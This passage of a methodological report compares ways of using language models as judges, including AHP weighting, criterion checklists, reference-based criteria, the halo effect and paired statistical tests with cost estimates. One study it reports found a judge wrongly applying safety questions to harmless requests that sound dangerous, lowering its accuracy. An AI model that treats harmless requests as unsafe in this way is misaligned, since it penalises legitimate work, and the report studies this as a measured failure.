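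In the same study, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini ordered the top ten universities from two published rankings, with and without automatic AHP agents. Ten universities form 45 pairs. On the QS ranking, AHP put one more pair in the published order for GPT-4o-mini and one fewer for Qwen2.5. On the U.S. News ranking, it put five more pairs in the published order for Qwen2.5 and two fewer for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers see this as evidence that their method also works in other fields, but it is weak evidence at best, because AHP improved the results in two cases and worsened them in the other two.

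### Why weak models gained in one study and lost in another

In He and colleagues' study, the least accurate judges gained most from AHP, while on the legal questions the weaker models lost most. One likely reason is that software did the calculations in He and colleagues' system, while the models did their own in the legal study. In He and colleagues' system, the model compares the criteria and supplies scores, and software builds the matrix, checks its consistency and calculates the weights. In the legal study, even a small model has to follow prompts to do every step in writing. It must choose criteria, fill in a matrix with the right reciprocals, turn it into weights, score every option, add up the totals and name the winner, and a mistake at any step can change the answer.

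Mistral's results on judicial ethics suggest a breakdown of this kind. On 15 yes-or-no questions, it got 13 right when it answered directly but only 3 with the manual agents, far fewer than the 7 or 8 expected from random guessing. Using criteria seems unlikely to have made its ethical judgments so much worse. It may often have failed to give a usable answer.

The choice of criteria doesn't seem to explain the wrong answers. The researchers used another language model to judge which AHP version produced criteria closest to those of the human annotators. For Mistral, the single agent was closest in 47 of 75 cases and AHP instructions in only 9. But Mistral answered 43.3 per cent of questions correctly as a single agent and 66.7 per cent with AHP instructions.

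The calculation is easy to get wrong, as the paper's printed formula for the manual agents' weights shows. The formula divides each entry by the total of its row instead of its column and then averages down the columns. Applied to the burn matrix, it gives correctness a weight of 0.106 and clarity 0.633, roughly the reverse of the proper weights. This is probably a misprint, and it may not have affected the results, because the prompts leave the arithmetic to the model.

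Lu and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Their method also uses a fixed matrix calculation outside the judge's replies. Adding criteria to plain comparison produced average gains of 3.4 points for the older GPT-3.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4. Weak models did not lose points on average in either of the studies that did the arithmetic outside the model.

But the studies differ in other ways that could matter just as much, including what they mean by a "weak" model. The gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 models can reason at length before they answer, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B come from an earlier generation that doesn't do this by default. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) found that small reasoning models can judge code better than much larger models without this ability. The weakest judge in the study by He and colleagues may therefore be more capable than any model in the legal study.

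The baselines differ too. On JudgeBench, direct scoring can give both answers the same score, so AHP can improve on it simply by separating them. A model that answers a legal question directly has to choose one option, so there are no ties for AHP to break. No study compared arithmetic done by software with arithmetic done by the model, using the same model and questions, so the explanation remains untested.

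None of the three studies tested the strongest judges of late 2026. He and colleagues' results suggest that such judges would gain little from AHP, but this extrapolates from four much smaller models. JudgeBench may now be too easy to settle the question, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, already gets almost all of its programming pairs right. That leaves very little room for any method to improve on a direct verdict.

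## Evidence on splitting judgements into criteria without AHP

Researchers have also tested separate criteria without any of Saaty's mathematics, combining the results by counting yes-or-no verdicts, averaging scores or fitting a regression to the scores. In these studies, separate criteria often increase agreement between judges. They improve accuracy less often, and sometimes reduce it.

Chen and colleagues' survey traces the splitting of language models' judgements into criteria to 2023, when *G-Eval* and similar systems turned unstated notions of quality into explicit dimensions. *FLASK* (2023) scored answers on a set of skills, and *HD-Eval* (2024) arranged criteria in a hierarchy. *InFoBench* (2024) split an instruction into yes-or-no requirements and counted how many an answer met, and *CheckEval* (2025) turned criteria into checklist questions. *RubricRAG* summarises this work as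 showing that fine-grained criteria consistently give more reliable assessments than coarse scores. Much of the work used models that are now several generations old, and newer experiments have more mixed results.

Single scores leave room for improvement. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most stable judges gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Ties were a bigger problem. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs, lower in 7.4 per cent and equal in 42.5 per cent. Any method that produces finer scores will look good against this baseline, even if its criteria don't help.

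### Yes-or-no criteria and agreement between judges

Malaquias Junior and colleagues used Prosa, their benchmark of Brazilian chats, to test whether scoring by separate criteria makes a ranking of models depend less on the choice of judge. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 each judged answers from 16 models to 1,000 conversations, using two methods. In one, the judge read a checklist for guidance and then gave a single overall score from 1 to 10. In the other, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of about 13 criteria, and a model's score was the share of all criteria that its answers met.

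| Method | Average rank correlation between judges | Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.986 | 7 of 16 |
| All criteria | 0.998 | 14 of 16 |
| Filtered criteria | 1.000 | 16 of 16 |

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks in the last column. With 16 models, about five swaps between neighbours would produce a correlation of 0.986, so the judges' overall scores already gave nearly the same ranking. With all the criteria, the two least similar judges' rankings differed by one swap. The perfect agreement in the last row is weaker evidence, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose which criteria to drop by looking at the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 models.

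The baseline used nearly as much computation as the method with criteria. The judge assessed all the criteria for an answer in one request, so both methods took one call per answer, apart from writing the criteria once.

Reliability across judges therefore improved with little downside, but the study has no human ratings, so it can't show whether validity also improved. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after reading three sample answers, one of which was its own. When the judges gave overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first. When they scored by criteria, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first. The criteria may have stopped Gemini 3 Flash from favouring its own model family, and may also have led every judge to apply GPT-5.2's standard for a good answer.

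In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model split scoring guides for three datasets into 75 sub-criteria, and the researchers measured how often five judges disagreed on each. The model then clarified the wording without seeing any human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with humans.

Judging all the criteria in one request also has a drawback. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the request, even for the same answer. For example, adding a criterion about tone could change the verdict on whether an answer mentions running water.

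### Many small questions instead of one choice

SESSE, the system that writes questions from a judge's past mistakes, replaces a single choice between two answers with a vote on many sub-questions. Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The baseline was the same judge's overall choice after step-by-step reasoning.

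They left out pairs on which the sub-question votes tied. The last two columns of the table include those pairs, with a SESSE tie counted as half right. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Overall choice, without ties | SESSE, without ties | Tied votes | Overall choice, all pairs | SESSE, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
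| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

All three judges did worse with sub-questions. Without ties, the loss was statistically significant for the two weaker judges but could be chance for Gemini 2.5 Flash. SESSE did worse despite using far more computation. With ten questions per cluster, it made about 282 calls per pair, while the baseline made one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with two questions per cluster, which still takes dozens of calls.

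The average doesn't show that accuracy rose sharply on some requests and fell sharply on others. On requests that a model should refuse, sub-questions about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9 to 91.5 per cent. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell by 27.1 per cent of its previous level, because the judge selected safety questions that didn't apply.

Lee and colleagues also examined the cases where the two methods disagreed. In about a quarter of them, the sub-questions favoured the wrong answer by a clear margin, with at least 65 per cent of the votes. The losses on code and reasoning occurred mainly because small questions can't establish whether a program runs or a whole derivation holds. For example, a judge can correctly identify which proof explains its steps more clearly but miss that one of those steps is false.

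SESSE's advantage is that a person can check each vote, which makes errors easier to trace. Lee and colleagues argue that this addresses the unreliability of overall verdicts. But they ran the judges at a temperature of zero and did not report how often repeated verdicts agreed, so their results do not show better reliability or validity.

### Criteria with quoted evidence

The most encouraging results for validity come from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. Their system, RULERS, works in three stages:

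1. A model turns a human scoring guide into a fixed checklist of 20 items, grouped into traits such as organisation and language.
2. The judge gives each item a 0, 1 or 2 and quotes passages from the text as evidence. Software checks that the quotations are really there.
3. A regression converts the trait scores into a final score, using 200 texts that people have already marked. A further adjustment matches the spread of the scores to the spread of the human ones.

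Hong and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models) on four datasets. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error. Across the 16 combinations of judge and dataset, RULERS averaged 0.558 and direct scoring averaged 0.359.

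The study also included two plainer ways of using criteria. Scoring each trait separately and combining the scores gave an average of 0.354, and a checklist in the style of *CheckEval* gave 0.370. On average, then, criteria alone did almost nothing. Giving every method the same adjustment to human scores led to much the same result. These are the figures for GPT-4o-mini with 200 marked texts:

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Separate traits | Checklist | RULERS |
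|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.541 | 0.496 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.090 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.561 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

RULERS is far ahead on both kinds of essay and only slightly ahead on the other two datasets. With 100 marked texts instead of 200, it falls behind direct scoring on the summaries (0.339 against 0.374).

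RULERS' lead on essays may come largely from the regression, which could use several trait scores from RULERS and learn how each relates to the human mark, but had only one final number to adjust for the other methods. Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, the evidence and the final adjustment in turn, and each removal lowered agreement, but they kept the regression throughout. On the argumentative essays, every reduced version scored at least 0.657, well above the best rival. A fair test of the checklist and the quotations would give the same regression the separate trait scores from the simpler method.

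Even so, agreement with people improved, which indicates better validity. Reliability seems to have improved too, since rewording or reordering the scoring guide changed RULERS's results relatively little. The methods did not use equal computation. RULERS used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many tokens as direct scoring, while the checklist used fewer than direct scoring on two datasets, about the same on the third and more on the fourth. RULERS also needs marked texts for every new task, which many evaluators don't have.

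### Criteria taken from a reference answer

A list of criteria is easier to get right when someone has already written a good answer. DeCE derives its criteria from such a reference answer and uses them to judge an answer's content piece by piece. *Thomson*, a report on language models for legal and other professional work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), gives a correlation of 0.78 between DeCE's scores and those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave each answer a single score.

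The gain in validity is large, but the evidence comes from four experts in one field, and three of DeCE's five developers also worked on the Thomson report. DeCE also takes more computation than a single score, because the judge must extract the criteria and then apply them. The comparison does not measure whether repeated verdicts agree.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) helps to explain when criteria from a reference are useful. The judge receives a question, a reference and an answer, and decides whether the reference fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support the answer. An incomplete answer counts as partly supported. Zhang compared several single-call prompts with similarly detailed instructions. One tells the judge to split the answer into claims and check them against the reference. Another tells it to split the reference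 into claims and look for them in the answer. A third asks for an overall verdict based on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

On ASQA, a set of questions that have several correct parts, half of the test answers were copies of the reference and half covered only some of the parts. The percentage of correct verdicts was:

| Judge | Splits the answer | Overall verdict | Splits the reference |
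|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

Splitting the answer into claims made every judge less accurate, because it draws attention to what the answer contains rather than what it leaves out. Burn answer B, for example, makes a single claim, which is true, so a judge that checks claim by claim finds nothing wrong, however much the answer leaves out. Zhang also tried a version that asked about completeness, but the judges were still less accurate than without splitting.

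Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain. It used 28 to 29 per cent more tokens than an overall verdict, a modest increase for gains of 12.5 to 21.3 points. Splitting the answer also used more tokens than the overall verdict on this dataset, but it performed worse.

However, the results depend on what counts as correct. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than an overall verdict. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, more leniently, counting some incomplete answers as fully supported. By those labels, splitting the answer came first and splitting the reference came last, though only a few verdicts separated them. Splitting the reference checks for omissions, which is also what the ASQA labels are based on, so the high scores in the last column show that the judges can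 find omissions, not that they are better at recognising truth in general.

### The halo effect

Separate scores add little if one impression determines all of them. If the tidy steps in burn answer A raise its score for correctness as well as for clarity, the judge is giving one overall verdict several times. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were more closely correlated than was plausible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to have LLM judges assess one criterion at a time.

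*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 LLM judges, which scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so high correlations between the scores aren't evidence of a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the part of each score predicted by the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured the correlations between the residuals. These correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

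In a smaller test with six of the cheaper judges, using a separate call for each competency roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, though one judge didn't improve. By Shen and colleagues' formula for overlapping criteria, five scores are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones if their errors have correlations of 0.31, and to about 3 if the correlations are 0.16. This method takes five calls instead of one, and a weaker halo doesn't guarantee that the scores are closer to the truth.

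RULERS tries to limit the halo effect within a single call by telling the judge not to give every trait the same score unless it can justify doing so. This might help, but it could also lead the judge to give different scores to traits that deserve the same one.

Using the same criteria also doesn't make judges equally strict. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all scored the same five competencies, but their average totals differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The judges' totals had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, and these correlations did not indicate how strict a judge was. Prosa's judges could also agree on a ranking while disagreeing on every score, which matters when there is a pass mark.

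Sunkavalli's results also suggest that repeating an overall score, so that direct scoring uses as many calls as a method with criteria, would probably make the score steadier and break some ties without making it much more accurate. Nine of the 12 judges were stable enough by the usual standard with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human markers.

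### How small errors add up

A judge that uses twenty criteria has twenty chances to make a mistake. The effect of those mistakes depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but if an answer has to pass every criterion, one mistake is enough to fail it. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time on each of five criteria gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

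*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found this sensitivity in a rule that ranks one essay above another only if no criterion favours the other. The study also compared separate criteria with an overall scoring guide. For an essay task with a very complicated guide, the overall version had a rank correlation of 0.437 with human judgements. Four of the five versions with separate criteria did slightly better, at 0.439 to 0.464, and the fifth did worse, at 0.388. Two tasks with simpler guides did not show the same advantage. Splitting may therefore help most when the overall guide requires the judge to consider too many things at once, though these differences are small.

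Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with the experts 89 to 98 per cent of the time when the experts found that an answer violated a criterion, but only 22 to 49 per cent of the time when the experts found that it met the criterion.

Suppose a judge recognises 35 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly passes 7 per cent of those it doesn't. An excellent answer that meets all ten criteria gets 3.5 points on average, and a mediocre one that meets five gets 2.1. The excellent answer still leads on average, but by 1.4 points instead of 5. If the errors are independent, the mediocre answer wins about 16 per cent of the time and ties just as often. The judge's strictness is a problem here because it leaves too few points to separate the answers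 reliably, though a stricter judge isn't necessarily worse.

Other judges do much better on individual criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested language models on 103 criteria for student answers in economics and medical education. For 91 of them, replacing one human marker with the best model for the task did not lower agreement within the group of markers. The paper also cites earlier research in which models agreed better with people on factual criteria, and notes that an overall score is harder for a model to give. It still recommends checking each criterion against human ratings, because the best setup varied between criteria.

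### Better instructions or a better scale

Some of the benefit of criteria may come from the detailed instructions that accompany them. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of instructions from the effect of the rating scale using item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their model, the probability that a judge using prompt $p$ gives text $j$ a score of at least $k$ is

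$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the text's quality according to the judge, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more becomes more likely than not, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores change with quality. Fitting the model to scores from several harmless variations of a prompt gives two measures. The first is how much the judge's use of the scale varies between versions, where lower is better. The second, called marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates.

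Choi and colleagues tested three changes on ratings of chatbot conversations. With more detailed instructions, the average variation between prompts fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for the six judges with complete figures. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.15, but for the seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, reasoning raised the variation from 0.15 to 0.33. Choi and colleagues recommend both changes, though neither improved marginal reliability much.

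The rating scale had the opposite effect. Moving from 3 to 5 points raised marginal reliability from about 0.80 to 0.93 on the three criteria tested, but going to 7 points brought no further gain. The finer scale thus let the judges record more differences between texts, whereas detailed instructions made them less sensitive to wording.

An evaluator can make both changes without splitting the judgement. A detailed overall prompt with a sensible scale is therefore a much better baseline than a bare request for a number. Zhang's overall verdict, which named the qualities to consider, shows how well this can work. However, neither measure establishes validity. When Choi and colleagues had models judge images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet for some ratings the models' estimates of quality levelled off or fell as human scores rose.

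### What research on people adds

Teachers have argued for much longer about whether to give an essay one overall mark or a separate mark for each criterion. In *Effects of Marking Method and Rater Experience on ESL Essay Scores and Rater Performance* (2011), Khaled Barkaoui had 60 people mark essays by learners of English both ways. Markers agreed with each other more when they gave overall marks, but each marker was more consistent when giving separate marks. A study that measures only agreement between markers, or only each marker's consistency, can therefore mislead.

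Prosa's judges agreed with each other more when they used criteria, while Barkaoui's markers agreed less. This is probably because the criteria were of different kinds. A person who marks "organisation" out of ten still has to decide what good organisation is, whereas a yes-or-no question about one specific point leaves less to interpret. Prosa also compared rankings of whole models over 1,000 conversations, which averages out many disagreements about single answers.

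People may show the halo effect at least as strongly as models do. When Sunkavalli had LLM judges and trained human markers score the same English essays on the same traits, the median judge showed a weaker halo effect than either human marker, at 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and people, suggested the opposite, so Sunkavalli treats the question as open. People would also need much more time to mark every trait separately, while a model can score each trait in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier scores.

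Dawes found that simple sums of separate measures predict better than experts' overall judgements, but most of these studies seem to show less benefit from splitting judgements than his finding would suggest. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, combining an LLM judge's separate trait scores was on average no better than asking the same judge for one score. Dawes' measures, such as test scores and earlier grades, came from different sources and had largely separate errors, which probably explains the difference. An LLM judge's scores for correctness, completeness and clarity all come from the same model reading the same text, so one mistake, such as treating ice as good for burns, can affect several of them. The criteria that improved validity most used information from other sources, either a reference answer, as in DeCE, or marks that people had already given, as in RULERS.

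## Running a fair comparison on your own data

None of the studies that compared AHP with direct scoring gave direct scoring as many calls to the judge as AHP, so their results can't separate the effect of criteria and weights from the effect of calling the judge more often. An evaluator can separate these effects for a particular task by running six methods on the same pairs of answers, with each method changing one thing. In their *Thomson* report, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend testing several alternatives instead of one naive baseline, to measure the value of splitting the judgement.

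### Six methods, one change at a time

The table assumes five criteria and one request per judgement.

| Method | Calls per pair | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 2 | – |
| Averaged scores | 10 | The judge scores each answer five times |
| Repeated comparison | 10 | The judge reads both answers together, five times in each order |
| Equal weights | 10 | Each comparison is about one of the five criteria, once in each order |
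| AHP weights | 10, plus 20 in total for the weights | Comparisons of the criteria set the weights |
| Repaired AHP | The same | Software repairs matrices that fail the consistency test |

If averaged scores beat the single score, noise and ties were limiting direct scoring, and repeating it is enough to fix that. If repeated comparison does better still, the judge benefits from seeing the answers side by side. If using criteria with equal weights improves results further, that is evidence that the criteria help, because the format and the number of calls stay the same. This holds only if the judge chooses from the same replies in both methods, such as "better", "slightly better" and "almost the same".

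The last three methods use the same judgements of the answers, so any difference between them comes from the weights alone. If you use one matrix for the whole test set, the result applies only to that matrix. To test AHP weighting or repair in general, you need many matrices, for example one per question. That adds 20 calls per question, so the averaged scores and repeated comparisons should get 30 calls per pair instead of 10.

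Another way to repair the comparisons is to ask the judge again about one pair of criteria. Yang and colleagues do this after showing the judge its earlier verdicts and reasons and warning it that they may be wrong. An evaluator who uses this method should count the extra calls.

An evaluator who plans to rate answers one at a time should rate each answer on each criterion instead of comparing answers in pairs, and then compare the result with averaged scores.

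### Why repetition needs its own test

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much averaging repeated scores improves a judge's accuracy. Judges scored four answers to each question in RewardBench 2 from 1 to 10, and were counted as correct when the right answer scored highest. Averaging eight scores per answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent. Adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, such as a reminder to check the mathematics, raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with one score per answer and by 2.1 with eight.

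Smaller models gained more from averaging, with increases of 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. He et al. found that AHP also helped weaker judges most, and attributed this to the structure it provides. Lail and Markham's results suggest that extra calls might have given the same benefit without any structure.

Ties also affect these figures, because Lail and Markham counted them as errors and averaging cut the share of questions with a tie from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, giving half credit for ties would have raised the two accuracies to 81.9 and 83.8 per cent, and the gain from averaging would have been about 2 points instead of 9.8. Some ties must have involved only wrong answers, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how much the scoring rule can affect the comparison.

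Methods that make the same number of calls can still differ in cost. Lail and Markham's eight scores cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the prompt once. When prompts or replies differ a lot in length, matching total cost is fairer than matching the number of calls.

### Rules for the test

Every method that compares answers should be run on each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other gets half credit. A tie also gets half credit, whichever method produces it.

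The evaluator should fix the criteria, the weights, the scale and the prompts before seeing any test labels. Lail and Markham committed their criteria to a code repository before collecting data. Liu and colleagues made their choices on a separate validation set and used the test labels only for the final results. All pairs from the same question should go into the same set.

Software should do all the arithmetic, including the weights and totals. All methods should be compared on the same pairs. In Lail and Markham's study, content filters blocked different questions for different prompts, so they had to check their results on the 1,710 questions that every main version had completed.

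Before paying for a full run, it is worth checking whether the judge's verdicts depend on the criteria, because the criteria's weights are irrelevant if they don't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health conversations while leaving the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8 per cent of verdicts flipped for answers from one model and 32.2 per cent for answers from another.

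Finally, the evaluator should repeat each method in full on some of the pairs and report how often the verdict stays the same. This measures reliability, so it belongs in a separate column from accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used a random 10 per cent of its material for repeat runs, which keeps the cost down. Repeats are still necessary at temperature zero. Lail and Markham gained 4.6 points by averaging eight scores at that setting, which would be impossible if the scores were identical.

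Varying the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter is also useful. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) judged the same pairs in both orders with three versions of the instructions and compared each result with the original. Choi and colleagues accept a judge as stable if, on their own measures, the variation between prompts is below 0.1 and marginal reliability is above 0.7.

### The McNemar test

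Because all the methods judge the same pairs, a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one method is right and the other wrong. Suppose AHP weights and equal weights give these results on 1,300 pairs, without any ties:

| | Equal weights right | Equal weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AHP weights right** | 897 | 117 |
| **AHP weights wrong** | 78 | 208 |

AHP weights are right on 1,014 pairs (78 per cent) and equal weights on 975 (75 per cent). The 897 pairs that both get right and the 208 that both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. If the methods were equally accurate, the other 195 pairs would split about evenly, like coin tosses. With $b=117$ and $c=78$, the test statistic is

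$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{39^2}{195}=7.8.$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95 per cent interval for the gain, 0.9 to 5.1 points, is more useful than the test alone.

Half credits don't fit into this table. If there are any, the evaluator can instead take the difference in credit on each pair (−1, −½, 0, ½ or 1) and divide the average difference by its standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant. Without half credits, this gives nearly the same answer as McNemar's test.

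The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several come from one question. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Four were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs.

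### How many pairs the test needs

Let $D$ be the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two methods is right, and $d$ the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level, Kotawala's formula becomes

$$N=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

With $D=0.15$ and $d=0.03$, this is $7.85\times0.1491/0.0009$, or about 1,300 pairs. Other values give:

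| Pairs on which one method is right and the other wrong | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,300 | 460 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 |

Many evaluators have only about 200 labelled pairs. At that size, with 15 per cent disagreement, the test can reliably detect only gains of about 7.5 points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes that smaller effects can be detected but are "more often missed than found".

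The number of pairs you need depends on how often the two methods disagree, as well as on the size of the gain. Equal and AHP weights often give the same verdict, which makes a small difference between them easier to detect. If they disagree on 6 per cent of pairs, about 690 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 2.6 points, the average that Yang and colleagues found.

Kotawala shows that users of several popular online calculators, including G\*Power, get half the correct sample size if they take the figure for two independent groups and apply the standard correction for paired data. In one example, the result was 515 instead of 1,028.

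Testing more than one difference among the six methods also raises the risk of a false positive. The natural tests are the five differences between neighbouring rows in the table of methods. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the five p-values to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. The evaluator would need about 1,900 pairs to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point gain at the 0.01 level.

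Even a large test set may be too small for results within one subject. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates that detecting a 75-to-25 split takes about 30 pairs on which the outcomes differ. If outcomes differ on 15 per cent of pairs, each subject needs 200 pairs. The protocol reports groups of 30 to 40 pairs without a significance test and marks those below 25 as insufficient.

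A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* treats two judges as about equal only if the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. An evaluator who wants to show that the cheaper method is good enough should choose such a margin in advance.

### What the test costs

For 1,300 pairs, the averaged scores, repeated comparisons and comparisons by criterion take 13,000 calls each, or 39,000 in total. The single scores are the first of the repeated ones, so they need no extra calls, and the weights add only 20. If a request to score one answer has 600 input tokens and a request to compare two has 1,000, the input comes to 33.8 million tokens. If each reply has 300 tokens, the output comes to 11.7 million.

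The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, with the 50 per cent discount for requests that don't need an immediate response. The last column assumes a judge that reasons at length and produces 3,000 output tokens per call.

| Judge | Standard price per million tokens, input / output | Cost with short replies | Cost with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5 | $31 |
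| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $92 | $619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $185 | $1,238 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $369 | $2,475 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 have the same price per token, but that price is a poor predictor of total cost when models differ in how much they reason (Willison, 2026). In this example, Sonnet with long reasoning costs more than Fable with short replies. A trial run of 50 pairs will give a better estimate of the cost than a price list. Repeating all the methods four more times on a tenth of the pairs adds 40 per cent to the cost.

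Human labels will often cost more than the judge. At five minutes per pair, labelling 1,300 pairs takes 108 hours. But if two methods give the same verdict on a pair, they are either both right or both wrong, so comparing them requires labels only for the pairs on which their verdicts differ. In the example, that is 195 pairs, or about 16 hours. The labellers shouldn't know which method preferred which answer. Estimating each method's accuracy, and not just the difference, also requires labels for a random sample of the remaining pairs.

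### Checking how much the weights matter

A sensitivity check needs no labels and no further calls to the judge, so it makes sense to do it before collecting labels. The evaluator halves and doubles each weight in turn, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and counts how many verdicts change. The table shows the results for the burn answers and four other invented pairs, with starting weights of 0.637 for correctness, 0.258 for completeness and 0.105 for clarity.

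| Pair | A's share on correctness, completeness, clarity | Winner | Changes that reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn answers | 0.25, 0.83, 0.75 | B | Correctness halved, completeness doubled |
| Second pair | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | A | None |
| Third pair | 0.50, 0.25, 0.75 | B | None |
| Fourth pair | 0.75, 0.17, 0.50 | A | Correctness halved, completeness doubled |
| Fifth pair | 0.25, 0.50, 0.90 | B | None |

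Testing six changes to the weights on five pairs gives 30 verdicts, four of which differ from the original verdicts. Halving the weight of correctness reverses two of the five verdicts, and so does doubling the weight of completeness. Changing the weight of clarity reverses none. An evaluator who has time to discuss only one judgement with experts should discuss how correctness compares with completeness.

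Equal weights are a bigger change. They reverse the verdict on three of these pairs and produce a tie on the third pair. On a real test set, the share of verdicts that change will usually be much lower. If switching to equal weights changes only 4 per cent of verdicts, AHP weights can gain at most 4 points, and the evaluator may decide not to test them.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, did a similar check on a ranking of nine models. The benchmark's criteria have weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The researchers tried equal weights and two other sets, and also tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn. In each case, at most one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, so Kendall's tau never fell below 0.944. But a ranking can be stable even if many individual verdicts change, since the changes may cancel out over many tasks. An evaluator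 who needs the right verdict on each pair should count how many verdicts change.

The same kind of check can show whether a result depends on a few answers. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) removed one model-written essay and one student essay at a time, and each of the four models stayed ahead of the students in all 36 combinations.

### Choosing a method

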